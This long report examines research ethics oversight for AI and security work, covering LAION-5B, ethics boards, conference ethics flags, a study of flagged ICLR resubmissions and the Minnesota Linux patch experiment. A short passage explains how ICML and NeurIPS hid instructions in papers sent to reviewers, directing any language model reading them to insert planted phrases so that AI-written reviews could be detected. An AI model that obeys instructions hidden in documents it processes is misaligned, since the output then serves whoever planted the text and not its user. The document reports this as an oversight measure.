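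- access for every reviewer from the day of submission, without a personal request to the authors, unless ethical reasons call for an established system of controlled access;
- an account of what the dataset can be used to evaluate, and under which assumptions.

Software checks the file and writes a report for the reviewers. The organizers can reject a paper without full review if the file is missing or contains only filler text. Reviewers can also raise an ethics flag when they are unsure how serious a problem is. The guidelines' examples include doubt about whether a dataset was collected with respect for privacy and consent.

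These rules make it harder to submit a dataset that nobody can inspect. They would probably not have stopped LAION-5B, because its makers had already disclosed most of what the rules require. The makers stated in the datasheet that the collection held sexually explicit, racist and abusive content, that face recognition could identify people in it and that nobody had notified those people. They did not know which links led to illegal images, so they could not have disclosed this on a form. Checking the images against hash lists would have caught many of the links, but that check is not mandatory for datasets.

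Wu, Ajmani and colleagues reviewed datasets from the NeurIPS track for their origins, distribution, licensing and ethical disclosures. They noted that ethics reviews and checklists exist but that nobody knew whether authors' practice was consistent.

### Why web data escapes an ethics board

The University of Washington's answer was an ordinary one. Under the Common Rule, the reasoning for a dataset like LAION-5B goes as follows:

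1. **The builder interacts with nobody.** A program reads web pages, and no researcher contacts or affects the people in them. They can be human subjects only if the researchers use identifiable private information about them.
2. **The information counts as public.** A picture on an open web page looks like something its owner chose to show. The definition requires information to be both identifiable and private, so a recognizable face on a public page does not meet it.
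3. **The builder is outside the system.** LAION is not a university, and companies paid for its work. Even if step 2 had come out differently, the rule would have given LAION no duty to seek review. Its only links to an ethics board were co-authors with university jobs.

Some other countries also exempt certain research from ethics review. In the United Kingdom, projects that use social media data need no ethics approval, and Swiss law and European Union rules exempt research on anonymized data, according to the World Health Organization's *Artificial intelligence-related health research* (2026). India is stricter and requires review even for the reuse of existing health datasets.

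Step 2 is the weak step. The Common Rule's test is whether a person can reasonably expect the information to stay private, but boards and researchers often use a quicker test, whether the file is on the open web. The two tests usually give the same result, but they differ when someone other than the person pictured uploaded the image. No victim of abuse expects images of it to be public, however many websites carry them. The LAION-5B team came close to admitting this problem. It assumed that whatever it found online "was intended to be shared freely", but added that some sites might have published confidential data and that people in photographs might not have agreed to the upload.

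### Does public mean harmless?

There are serious arguments for exempting public data from review. Researchers don't need permission to count the adjectives in a newspaper, and they couldn't get consent from everyone in 5.85 billion pictures. Openness also makes outside audits possible. Thiel could audit LAION-5B because LAION had published it, while outsiders cannot search the private collections that companies use. If review made open datasets too burdensome to publish, companies might keep collecting the same pictures without anyone checking them.

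That is an argument against asking everyone for consent, but it does not show that the data are harmless. Illegal content is the clearest example of harmful data, because every copy adds to the harm to the victim.

Re-identification is another risk. WHO describes a researcher in New Zealand who received chest X-rays from a public health service with a university committee's approval. The researcher removed the patients' identities and shared the images with researchers worldwide. A later project showed that a computer could tell which X-rays came from the same person, so anyone with one named X-ray of a patient could find that patient's "anonymous" ones. The hosting platforms received a request to take the dataset down. The committee had approved the first project, but the risk arose from what others could later do with the data. Linking an image to a named person is easier still with faces,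 because the picture itself identifies the person.

People may also have a reasonable claim over words they posted openly. British researchers collected posts from a Reddit forum for people with schizophrenia, anonymized them and published an analysis in 2024. The forum required researchers to get the moderators' approval, but the team had not asked. The researchers had reported ethical approval, but they retracted the paper after complaints, according to Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?*. The moderators later let members flag that they did not want to be studied, and nobody did. That suggests the members cared more about researchers asking the forum for permission than about choosing individually, much as in the Zurich case.

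### The contrast with patient records

Medical records get the most review of any data that AI researchers use. A hospital study that uses identifiable records usually needs each patient's consent or a waiver, and privacy law also applies. International guidelines for health research allow a committee to waive consent only if the study has important social value. Many health databases also have a data access committee, which decides who may use the data and on what terms.

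These protections depend on where the record is. The Decoder's *Patient images in LAION datasets are only a sample* reports that a patient's image turned up in a LAION dataset without consent. A researcher who asked a hospital for that image would have needed several people to agree, but once it was on a web page, a program collected it along with other images.

Ethics review can fail even inside a health service. According to WHO, Britain's National Health Service gave identifiable patient records to DeepMind, Google's AI company, without explicit consent or ethics committee review. Both parties claimed that the patients had given implied consent.

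### What the WHO report finds and asks for

WHO's report, published in September 2026, covers health research that uses or tests AI and argues that present oversight of it may be inadequate. Rules on what needs review are vague and leave out several kinds of AI study. Committees often lack technical expertise, and their members are mostly volunteers with too many applications to read. Many AI researchers have no training in research ethics, and companies may review their own projects or skip review.

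The report's most useful criticism is that ethics committees examine a plan before the research starts, but bias, new uses of the data and wider social effects tend to appear later. Guidelines already call for further review during a study, but committees often neglect it for lack of resources. NeurIPS reviewed LAION-5B only after its release, and a single review at that stage would also miss problems.

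WHO does not want ethics committees to review everything. Its experts feared that a wider mandate would overwhelm them, and they suggest that data access committees, or specialized bodies that do not exist yet, take some of the work. For projects that do reach an ethics committee, WHO suggests that:

- institutions give committees more money, staff and training, and appoint members who know AI;
- committees ask researchers for a risk assessment, an assessment of effects on society and an assessment of the datasets behind the model, including any tests for bias;
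- committees include someone from an affected group, such as patients or the workers who label data;
- countries with little AI health research set up one specialized national committee, or share one with their neighbors.

Funders get involved earlier and have leverage that committees lack. WHO suggests that they ask applicants to identify the risks to participants and society and explain how they will address them. Funders could also require training in AI research ethics as a condition of funding, write their ethical requirements into enforceable contracts, and have researchers report at the end on what problems arose.

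Nearly all of WHO's proposals are optional. WHO calls them "considerations" and a starting point, and it declines to say which projects a committee must review. It outlines one approach, modeled on the European Union's AI Act, in which committees would examine high-risk projects closely and the rest might go through a faster procedure. A general dataset like LAION-5B would fall outside the report's scope unless someone used it for health research, even though it contained at least some medical images.

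### The people who label data

LAION used no paid labelers because it sorted its data with CLIP. Most AI projects still need people to describe images, rate a model's answers or remove disturbing material. Companies often recruit these crowd workers through online platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, and many of those who filter content live in poorer countries. WHO reports low pay and psychological distress among them, often with no access to counseling.

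Whether they are human subjects depends on what the researchers want to learn. WHO follows an analysis by Kaushik and colleagues, who distinguish these situations:

- **The researchers study the workers.** They might test how different instructions change people's answers and then draw conclusions about people in general. The workers are human subjects, and an ethics board should review the study or declare it exempt.
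- **The workers only produce labels.** Someone who marks tumors on a scan is doing a research assistant's job and supplies no information about themselves. The study doesn't necessarily need review.
- **The researchers do both in separate studies.** One project collects labels along with facts about the workers. A later project removes the names and analyzes the workers. Neither may trigger review, though a single study with the same content would have.

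The Common Rule protects people whom research is *about*, which is a poor match for who is at risk of harm. A worker who spends the day labeling violent images is at more risk than someone who answers a harmless questionnaire, but only the second is clearly a human subject. New Zealand partly addresses this by allowing ethics committees to consider the safety of the research team, which can include crowd workers.

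Published papers are a poor guide to how often research gets ethics review. Retraction Watch cites a 2021 analysis of studies that used Reddit data, in which only 13.9% mentioned an ethics board or anything similar. Some of the others may have had a review or an exemption and not reported it. The datasheet that LAION filled in is more useful because it includes questions about who collected the data, how much they were paid and whether anyone reviewed the ethics of the work, though a dataset's makers write the answers themselves.

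WHO wants researchers to declare any use of crowd workers, even when they doubt that ethics review applies, and to check how the companies that supply the workers treat them. It also calls on governments to extend labor protections to all data workers. Those protections would probably do more for pay and working conditions than changing the workers' status as human subjects, because an ethics board reviews one study at a time and a labeler may work on dozens.

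## Ethics flags at ICLR and other AI conferences

LAION-5B went through the datasets track of NeurIPS, but most papers go through the main track there or at two other large AI conferences, ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). These conferences fill much of the role that journals have in other sciences. Each sends submissions to volunteer reviewers, who can put an ethics flag on a paper if they have ethical concerns about it.

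Conference ethics review can cover privately funded work and studies that involve no people, but authors have usually collected their data and run their experiments before anyone reads the submission.

### A paper's path through NeurIPS 2026

Authors who submitted to NeurIPS 2026 had to complete a checklist on reproducibility, research ethics and effects on society. They also had to follow the conference's Code of Ethics, which requires them to pay participants fairly and get any review their institution demands for studies on people. If the institution has no formal process, NeurIPS (2026) accepts an informal equivalent, such as a review by the authors' peers. Answering "no" on the checklist is not usually a reason for rejection, and NeurIPS tells reviewers to reward authors who are open about possible harms.

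The review form lists eight kinds of major concern, from improper research on people to environmental impact. Reviewers who are sure of a serious problem are supposed to raise it with the area chair, the senior reviewer who handles the paper. A paper whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal, for example, plainly violates the code and needs no expert opinion. The ethics flag is for reviewers who suspect a problem and want a specialist to look at it.

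Flagged papers go to volunteer ethics reviewers, who read up to five papers each. In 2026 their main review period ran from July 6 to July 20, according to NeurIPS's call for volunteers (2026). The reviewers check whether the flagged concern is valid, look for others and suggest ways to reduce the risk. Under NeurIPS's *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines* (2024), a paper does not have to remove the risk completely.

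Authors can read and reply to the ethics reviewers' comments, but they cannot upload a revised paper at that stage, so they can only promise changes in a later version. The program committee alone then decides whether to accept the paper. Ethics reviewers cannot reject it, though in extreme cases the program chairs, who run the process, may reject a paper on ethical grounds regardless of its scientific merit. NeurIPS can also investigate a paper after acceptance and revoke its publication. Outsiders rarely see the ethics reviews, which become public only if the paper is accepted and its authors choose to publish them.

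### What the other conferences count as a problem

Under ICLR's current author guidelines (2026), authors must acknowledge the conference's code of ethics when they submit, but an ethics statement is optional. ICLR describes the code as a set of principles that "should not be seen as prescriptive".

ICLR reported that its 2023 program chairs went through 190 flagged papers, dealt with many themselves and passed the harder ones to an ethics committee, which discussed at least 20 in detail. Papers with an average score above 4.5 out of 10 got priority, since the others had little chance of acceptance. This saves time, but a low-scoring paper may get only one reviewer's comment about its ethics before its authors submit it elsewhere.

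Under ICML's *Research Ethics*, authors should discuss risks directly tied to their methods, data or application, but need not deal fully with speculative misuse of a general-purpose method. Authors who study people should show that they followed their institution's procedure for ethics approval or qualified for an exemption. Reviewers can also count ethics against a paper without flagging it, because ICML's (2026) scoring scale lists "unaddressed ethical considerations" among the reasons for the lowest score. NeurIPS uses the same words. Counting flags therefore underestimates how often ethics affects a decision.

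ACL Rolling Review sets the most explicit threshold. It is a shared reviewing service for conferences on computational linguistics (CL) and natural language processing (NLP), the study of software that handles human language. Its *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing* asks reviewers to look for "substantial" ethical issues, meaning an "increased risk of harm outside the current norms of NLP or CL research". One example is a team that lies to a website's moderators to get an account, copies users' private posts and releases them with the usernames attached. Another is a paper on a system that could out someone, correctly or not, as gay or transgender. In the sample review of that paper, the reviewer sees no way to avoid the harm and says the authors can at best promise not to release their model, data and code.

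Missing paperwork from an American-style review board does not meet the threshold by itself, since many researchers work under other systems. Alikhani and Prabhakaran (2024) add in *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* that a paper does not need a full ethics review merely because it uses human annotators, covers a sensitive topic or deals with medicine or law. They wrote the guidelines partly because most flags arrived without a usable explanation. Ethics chairs screen flagged papers and send on only those that need a full review.

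A threshold based on the field's norms keeps reviewers from imposing their own country's rules on everyone, but it can let a harmful practice pass because it is common. If most researchers in a field collect people's posts without asking, another paper that uses posts collected this way adds no risk "outside the current norms".

### How rarely ethics stops a paper

NeurIPS introduced ethics review in 2020 but could not reject a paper on ethical grounds alone until 2021, according to *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation* (Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2022). The organizers still described the 2021 process as "educational, not prohibitive", and the results fit that description. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 main-track submissions, or 2.9%. The chairs accepted eight papers on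 condition that their authors fix ethical problems, and all eight were eventually accepted. They rejected one other because its authors could not realistically make the necessary changes in time.

In 2023, ICLR accepted five flagged papers conditionally. It accepted the others after clarification or rejected them on technical merit. NAACL, the North American computational linguistics conference, accepted six papers conditionally and rejected one in 2021, according to its *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* (2021). NeurIPS still describes rejections on ethical grounds as rare and says it has invited the authors to revise and resubmit.

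Ethics flags may affect a paper even when they do not lead directly to its rejection. In 2021 NeurIPS accepted 16% of flagged papers, against 25.6% of all submissions, and authors withdrew flagged papers more often. The flags may not have caused the difference, since some reviewers flagged papers simply because they were badly presented.

The flags were also unreliable. NeurIPS had two separate committees review 882 of the 2021 papers to see how consistent their decisions were. One committee flagged 23 and the other 22, but only three papers were on both lists. When two ethics reviewers read a flagged paper, both saw no ethical issue in about 35% of cases, and they disagreed in another 26%. Reviewers also missed papers that used datasets their makers had withdrawn for ethical reasons, and the organizers found these only through a late keyword search.

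If the overlap of three papers reflects how often a second committee notices a problem, a flagged paper that goes to another conference has perhaps one chance in seven of being flagged again.

### What authors change after a rejection

In September 2026, researchers at MIT and Harvard published *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte et al., 2026), a study of what happens to papers with ethics flags. They used ICLR because, unlike NeurIPS and ICML, it makes all submissions and reviews public, including those of rejected papers. They collected 47,893 submissions and 185,194 reviews from 2021 to 2026 and found 2,498 flagged papers. The annual number rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026.

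The flagged papers included 1,857 that ICLR had rejected or their authors had withdrawn. The team searched a large index of scholarly work for later versions, using title variants, authors' surnames and key terms because authors often rename a paper before resubmitting it. The search returned 6,618 candidates, which the team narrowed to 601 likely matches. They then read each pair and identified 446 resubmissions.

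For each one, they found the concern in the original review, compared the relevant parts of the two versions and chose one of five categories. "Procedures" here covers consent, oversight, data access and release, and "methods" covers data, models, evaluations and experimental design.

| Change after the flag | Resubmissions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No observable change | 217 | 48.7% |
| Mainly wording, such as a longer discussion of harms | 153 | 34.3% |
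| Both procedures and methods | 57 | 12.8% |
| Mainly procedures | 14 | 3.1% |
| Mainly methods | 5 | 1.1% |

In 83.0% of cases, the authors ignored the concern or changed only how they wrote about it. In the other 17.0%, they made changes such as removing identifying details, adding safety tests, restricting access to data, or introducing consent or ethics-board review.

Nishi and colleagues coded whether authors acted on a concern, not whether it was justified, so the 83.0% does not measure wrongdoing. Some authors may have had nothing to fix. Suppose that 35% of the 446 flags were baseless, the share that both ethics reviewers considered baseless at NeurIPS in 2021, and that none of those led to a change. Methods or procedures would then have changed in 76 of the remaining 290 or so cases, or 26%. That is better, but most justified concerns would still not have changed the research.

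The 17.0%, by contrast, may overstate reviewers' influence. Comparing two versions of a paper cannot show whether a team added a safety test because a reviewer asked for it or would have added it anyway.

The sample has gaps as well. The study traced about a quarter of the rejected and withdrawn papers, and many papers flagged in 2026 had little time to reappear. Some authors may have abandoned a project because of a flag, and the study would miss this effect, which would be the strongest. The study also leaves out the 641 flagged papers that ICLR accepted, whose authors had the most reason to satisfy their reviewers. It therefore measures a flag's effect only after the conference has lost its influence over the authors. It covers only ICLR, though the researchers expect the same pattern at conferences with a similar review process.

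### What the authors said

To learn why authors made changes, the team read the full review histories of 25 papers. In most cases, only one of three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern, while the others discussed technical matters. Authors often responded at length and conceded part of the criticism while reviewers could still raise their scores, but removed some of those concessions from the next version after the paper was rejected. Several authors treated the concern as a disagreement about the customs of their field.

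The team also asked a researcher from each paper for an interview, and three of the 25 agreed. One said the resubmission was "mostly similar", with extra tables and metrics, and that peer reviews serve "mostly to filter out papers". Another had rewritten the introduction and abstract but left the methods and results essentially unchanged, and this researcher compared review to a "coin flip".

The remaining interview fits the study's argument less easily. This researcher accepted several concerns as "fair points" but described review as "really about an editorial process". The team cut the part of the paper that reviewers disliked and rewrote the introduction for computer scientists. But it also recruited 5,000 participants for another round of annotation, a large change to the research itself. Three people cannot represent thousands of authors, and those who volunteer to talk about a rejection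 may feel more strongly about it than most.

### Whether the review comes too late

The case for conference review is that it improves what gets published. Authors who document where their data came from or restrict access to it make later misuse less likely, even if a reviewer had to push them. The chairs of the 2022 ethics review at NeurIPS wanted to educate authors about harms and dual use rather than penalize them, and they declined to require ethics-board approval because access to boards varies widely between countries. Authors may also plan a study more carefully if they know they will have to complete a checklist, an effect that flag counts would not capture.

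An objection to reviewing ethics at submission is that nobody can get consent for an experiment that is already over. The chairs of the 2021 North American conference came to this view after running an ethics review. They still thought ethics review was highly valuable, but concluded that as much of it as possible should happen before submission, and that a program committee is not the best group to do it.

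Whether ethics review at a conference can prevent harm depends on when the harm occurs. A reviewer who reads a paper before its dataset or model is released can still prevent harm from the release. But improving the paper's ethics section doesn't help people whom the researchers have already deceived or exposed. This was the case in the experiment on Reddit users, where a flag from a conference reviewer would have come months after the last comment was posted.

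Nishi and colleagues propose three changes:

- Authors who resubmit a paper would confidentially tell the new conference about any earlier ethics flag and whether they changed the research or disputed the concern. An independent ethics reviewer would assess it, and the ordinary reviewers would not learn about the earlier review.
- Conferences would require a short ethics submission at an early stage, while the authors could still change their data collection and experiments.
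- Conferences would match reviewers more closely to a paper's field, so that authors find it harder to dismiss criticism as a misunderstanding.

The first proposal is the most practical because it directly addresses the problem that a second committee will probably not notice the same issue, and it lets authors contest a mistaken flag. It depends on their honesty, although anyone could check the public record for ICLR papers. An early submission would do more good but take far more work. NeurIPS received 13,321 papers in 2023 (NeurIPS, 2023), and many researchers do not know at the start of a project which conference they will choose, or whether the project will lead to a paper.

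### Preprints

People can still read a paper after a conference rejects it, because most AI researchers post their work on arXiv. This is a free online archive of preprints, which are papers that have not been peer reviewed. NeurIPS allows researchers to post there, and ICLR explicitly permits it during review. A paper may therefore have been public for months before anyone flags it.

The archive's moderators check that a submission is a scholarly work, belongs in its subject category and meets basic standards of form. They do not carry out peer review or ethics review, and authors need not show that an ethics board approved their study. By contrast, the medical preprint server medRxiv has authors declare which ethics body approved or exempted their research.

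ICLR's rules keep flagged papers public. Authors cannot delete a paper after the submission deadline, and withdrawn and rejected papers stay on the reviewing site with their authors' names attached. This openness made the study of resubmissions possible. It also lets visitors to the site see the criticism beside the paper, but readers who find the same paper on arXiv see no sign of the flag. The consequences are most serious for papers that explain how to carry out an attack, many of which go to security conferences with their own ethics rules.

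### Publishers' rules and the visualization audit

Publishers of journals and conference proceedings rely on a simpler device, a statement in the paper about who approved the research. Besançon and Isenberg (2026), in *More Than 63% of IEEE VIS Research Liable to be Retracted*, collected the rules of four major publishers for studies on people:

| Publisher | What authors must provide |
|---|---|
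| IEEE | The name of the ethics board, or the reason no board reviewed the study; a statement that participants consented, or the reason they did not |
| Wiley | The name of the board and any approval number; approval must come before the study starts |
| Elsevier | The date and reference number of the approval; a statement that participants consented |
| ACM | Evidence that they met local ethical and legal standards, which ACM may demand even after publication |

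Besançon and Isenberg then checked whether authors follow the IEEE rule. They read all 255 papers from the 2024 and 2025 editions of IEEE VIS, a data visualization conference. The field is close to AI, and its researchers often test their tools on people. Human participants were involved in 189 of the papers. Only 26 of those reported both informed consent and an ethics approval or exemption, and six of the 26 also gave an approval number. The other 163 papers, or 63.9% of all 255, broke the rule.

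The two researchers call their own title alarmist. A study may have had ethics approval even if the paper doesn't mention it, and many of these studies asked people to do nothing riskier than use a computer. The researchers also defined human participants broadly, counting even informal feedback from a single expert. Each of them coded one year's papers alone and used a language model to check for mistakes. For the 2025 papers, the coder and the model clearly disagreed 25 times, and the model was right in 11 of those cases. Another team might get slightly different numbers but would probably reach the same overall conclusion.

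A paper can also include an ethics statement that is worthless. Besançon had earlier helped expose a French medical research institute that used one approval number in 248 papers, covering different populations and countries. Critics then turned to Besançon's own papers, some of which lacked the required statements. Investigations cleared the work, but it took much effort to reconstruct what each institution had required at the time.

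Enforcement has since begun. The IEEE VR conference on virtual reality announced for 2026 that it would reject papers before peer review if they did not state whether an ethics review had taken place, though its chairs were lenient in doubtful cases. IEEE VIS asked for this information during revision of papers it planned to accept. These rules make authors disclose what conference reviewers otherwise have to guess, but the disclosure does not show whether the ethics review was any good.

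### When the reviewers are the subjects

Conferences also run experiments on their own reviewers. At NeurIPS 2026 the organizers tested how AI assistance affects peer review by randomly assigning each participating reviewer's papers to one of three conditions: no AI help, free use of a language model built into the reviewing site, or use of the model with structured guidance. Area chairs judged the reviews without knowing the condition. Reviewers and authors had to consent, and the system replaced their names with random codes.

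An ethics board reviewed this experiment before it began. NeurIPS says that an institutional review board approves all its experiments on the review process, and its study page (NeurIPS, 2026) lists the board at the University of Texas at Austin as the contact for questions about participants' rights. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) had already reported board approval for the experiment with two committees. The Texas board also found that a related study of AI-written reviews for EMNLP, a language-processing conference, was exempt, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Study Details* (2026).

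In another test in 2026, ICML hid instructions in the files it sent to reviewers, telling any language model that read a paper to include two odd phrases in its review. The organizers drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a person was very unlikely to use both by chance. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) reported in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that the method caught 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use AI. ICML rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because their designated reviewers were among those caught.

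NeurIPS hid similar instructions in its papers that summer. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, first rejected a paper because he believed its authors had planted the text. Auer objected that the trap treated reviewers as suspects. Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML, said researchers there had overwhelmingly supported it.

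Neither account mentions an ethics board. The Common Rule would probably not have required a review, because the organizers were enforcing a rule that reviewers had accepted, not running a study to produce general knowledge. But the hidden instructions led ICML to reject hundreds of papers, including work by co-authors who had broken no rule, while the experiment that a board did approve could do little harm to a participant.

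## The Linux kernel patch experiment and the review of security papers and talks

Papers on attacking systems, including AI systems, often go to security conferences. These conferences wrote most of their present ethics rules after an experiment on the people who maintain Linux.

The kernel is the core of the Linux operating system, which runs most of the world's servers. Anyone can propose a change, called a patch, by emailing it to the maintainers, the developers who decide what goes in. In August 2020 Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu, computer scientists at the University of Minnesota, tested whether maintainers would catch patches that fixed something minor but added a security flaw. They called these patches "hypocrite commits" and did not tell the maintainers about the test. A timeline by the Linux Foundation's advisory board, quoted by Machek (2021) on the kernel mailing list, records five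 emails sent under false identities.

One of the five patches was unrelated to the study and went out by accident. Another was correct, and the maintainers accepted it. They rejected the three flawed ones, though not always because they had spotted the flaw. No bad code reached Linux users, but the maintainers had spent time on the patches. According to a reader's comment under LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), one maintainer had tried to mentor the supposed newcomer.

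### How the paper got through

The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference, accepted the paper. The paper's four reviewers put it in the top 5% of submissions. One mentioned a possible ethical concern, but IEEE S&P (2021) later admitted that nobody followed it up. Because all four reviewers wanted to accept the paper, the program committee did not discuss it at its online meeting.

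In November 2020 the authors posted the abstract on Twitter, and other researchers objected that the study was an experiment on people. The conference chairs did not ask the authors to consult their university's ethics board until after these objections. The board ruled that the study was not human-subjects research and so lay outside its jurisdiction, and the conference kept the paper.

The board's answer is defensible on a narrow reading of the question, since the authors could say they were studying how patches get approved, not the people who approve them. The program committee could not agree on this point, but it found that the authors had given the board too little detail about the experiment.

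The conference reviewers instead judged whether the paper offered new insights, and they thought it did. The chairs then took the board's finding that it had no jurisdiction as reassurance about the study itself. None of them had considered the burden on the maintainers or what might have happened if a flawed patch had been accepted.

The paper might still have appeared if the same research group had not sent Linux five more patches for a different project in April 2021. These were sent in good faith but were of poor quality, according to the University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021). The kernel developer Greg Kroah-Hartman took them for another test and banned the university from contributing. The university's computer science department suspended the research on April 21, the day its leaders learned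 the details, according to its *Statement from CS&E on Linux Kernel research* (2021). Kernel developers then re-examined the group's earlier patches, and another commenter at LWN counted 85 people whom the advisory board thanked for this work.

The program committee then investigated the study properly. It concluded that the study had broken established ethical guidelines, and that the researchers could have learned at least as much from a controlled experiment on a simulated project, with far less potential for harm. It also found that the paper's description of the patches was ambiguous and in places misleading, and that the experiments did not support the paper's main claims. The authors withdrew the paper before the committee could vote on retracting it.

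### Was it an experiment on people?

Some LWN readers thought the outrage was overdone. One compared the study to the fake phishing emails that companies send their own staff, and pointed out that a real attacker would not have published a paper. Another reader replied that someone senior authorizes a phishing test, and that employees have usually agreed to terms that allow it. One of the four researchers who first complained to the conference argued that wasting people's time without their consent is also a harm, and that publicly funded universities must meet a higher standard than private businesses.

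The phishing comparison weakens the case for the experiment, because it suggests that the researchers could have asked someone with authority over the kernel for permission without telling individual maintainers. The Reddit experiment raised the same issue four years later, when researchers could have approached the forum's moderators.

The experiment also harmed people who had no part in it. Machek pointed out that on April 29 a kernel developer was still describing patches from Minnesota addresses as sent in "bad faith", although the deceptive ones had come from Gmail accounts the year before. Machek asked whether the developers owed the university an apology as well.

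The kernel community has since added *Researcher Guidelines* to the Linux kernel documentation. Anyone may study public code and mailing lists, but before experimenting on developers' behavior, researchers must fully disclose the experiment to the individual developers and get their explicit agreement. The guidelines count sending patches as interacting with developers. These rules are stricter than the phishing model, because they rule out testing maintainers without their knowledge.

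### The Menlo Report

The guidelines that the program committee applied come from the Menlo Report, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012. It applies the Belmont Report's three principles to research on computers and networks. Researchers must still weigh harms against benefits (beneficence) and share the burdens fairly (justice). Respect for persons now also requires them to consider people whom the work affects but who are not its subjects. The report adds a fourth principle, respect for law and public interest, which requires researchers to obey the law, be open about their methods and answer for what they do.

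The wider reading of respect for persons includes people whom an ethics board may not count as human subjects. The committee had "no doubt" that the study had violated the autonomy of "secondary stakeholders", whether or not the maintainers were human subjects.

Security researchers were slow to adopt the report. *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, ACM CCS security conference, November 2026) examined 99 calls for papers from the four leading security conferences and found no mention of the report before 2022. The 20 researchers interviewed for the study tended to find the report hard to act on. The Department of Homeland Security has since marked the report as archived and has not replaced it.

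### What security conferences require now

After the Minnesota case, IEEE S&P promised a standing ethics committee for its 2022 edition and boxes on the submission and review forms for raising concerns. An ethics board's approval would not exempt a paper from this review. USENIX Security set up a similar committee the same year, and NDSS, another of the four leading conferences, now has one too. CCS leaves ethics concerns to the chairs of its subject tracks. As at the machine-learning conferences, reviewers flag a paper, one or two committee members question its authors, and the committee advises the program chairs, who decide.

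Nine of the people Hantke and colleagues interviewed mentioned the Linux paper as a reason for these changes. One called it merely "a catalyst", and others pointed to the growth of the conferences, whose reviewers no longer all fit in one room.

USENIX Security went furthest. In 2025 it began to require an ethics section in every paper, which caught many authors off guard. Hantke and colleagues report a rejection rate of over 20% in the first cycle, due mainly to missing ethics sections. For the August 2026 symposium, USENIX's *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2026) set out what this section, an appendix of up to one page, had to contain:

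1. The authors name everyone whom the research or its publication might affect, including companies, society at large and the research team.
2. They state which ethical principles they considered, with Menlo's four as a starting point, and describe the possible harms. A violation of someone's rights counts even if it causes no tangible damage.
3. They explain what they did to reduce each harm and which harms remain.
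4. They justify two separate decisions, to do the research and to publish it.

Under the guidelines, an ethics board's approval is not enough, because boards are not expected to understand security research. Authors also should not rely on what earlier papers did. Before experimenting on live services, including those that give access to non-public AI models, researchers must first analyze the burden the experiment could place on the provider and its other users, including "human effort". Researchers who deceive people should generally explain the deception to them afterwards.

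The Minnesota team would have had trouble with nearly all of this. It would have had to list the maintainers as people it affected, explain why a simulated project would not have been enough, and say why it had not debriefed anyone. But it would have written this after sending the patches. Hantke and colleagues cite two proposals for earlier review. Researchers could register a study before they begin, or universities could share specialized boards that review security research at the planning stage.

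USENIX has already loosened its rule, and for the 2027 symposium the appendix is only "strongly encouraged". Reviewers must still evaluate the ethics of every submission, and they can ask for more information or reject a paper on ethical grounds. But USENIX expects established kinds of research to need little analysis. The looser rule may be sensible, because several of the interviewees had warned that too much regulation produces mere compliance, such as authors letting a language model write the ethics section. The drawback is that authors who see no problem in their work, like the Minnesota authors, are the most likely to omit the appendix.

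The CCS 2026 template includes an ethics section and follows the stricter 2026 USENIX policy. ACM CCS tells authors that an ethics board's approval is "neither strictly necessary nor always sufficient".

### Disclosing a flaw before publishing it

A security researcher who finds a flaw is supposed to privately tell whoever can fix it and allow time for a repair before publishing. Ethics boards rarely deal with this ethical duty, which is usually called responsible or coordinated disclosure.

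In its 2026 guidelines, USENIX warns that publishing a flaw too early exposes users to anyone who reads the paper, but that staying silent is also dangerous because an attacker may find the same flaw independently. Researchers should therefore report a flaw as soon as they discover it, and say in the paper whom they told and what happened as a result. USENIX may reject a paper if its authors have told nobody by the time they submit and cannot make a convincing case for waiting. When a flaw affects many organizations, USENIX suggests going through a coordinating body such as CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. An attack that works on several companies' AI models would be one example.

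This duty can conflict with the conference's demand for openness. USENIX wants authors to share the code and data behind their results, which for a paper on attacks may include a working attack. It lets authors hold material back because of "adversarial risk", but they must explain why.

### What published papers report

*Ethics in Computer Security Research* (Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) examined all 1,154 papers published at the four conferences in 2024, before any of them required an ethics section.

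| What the paper reports | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No discussion of ethics | 839 | 72.7% |
| Some discussion of ethics | 315 | 27.3% |
| No mention of review by an ethics board | 974 | 84.4% |
| Approval by an ethics board | 121 | 10.5% |
| Exemption from board review | 19 | 1.6% |
| Disclosure of flaws | 257 | 22.3% |
| The Menlo Report, by name | 36 | 3.1% |

The 839 papers are less of a concern than their number suggests, because most contained proofs, theory, better system designs or methods for finding flaws, and neither studied people nor reported a specific vulnerability. Of the 116 papers that did involve human subjects, 102 discussed ethics. The disclosure figure is not a compliance rate, because the study does not report how many of the 1,154 papers had a flaw to disclose.

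Only 159 papers weighed harms against benefits, the step that everyone had skipped in the Minnesota case. Authors mostly wrote about ethics where a familiar procedure existed, such as a consent form or a report to a manufacturer.

Sri Ramulu and colleagues also interviewed 24 security researchers, many of whom relied on instinct and experience to judge what was ethical. Several had dropped projects for ethical reasons, and those projects don't appear in counts of published papers. One interviewee had seen authors tell a board as little as possible to get an easy approval. Another doubted that reviewers can ever establish whether a study was ethical, since they can assess only whether the write-up addresses the issues.

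### Talks at Black Hat and DEF CON

Many attacks on AI systems become public through talks at hacker conferences, without an academic paper. The two best-known are Black Hat, a commercial series for security professionals, and DEF CON, a larger and less formal convention that follows Black Hat's main event in Las Vegas each summer.

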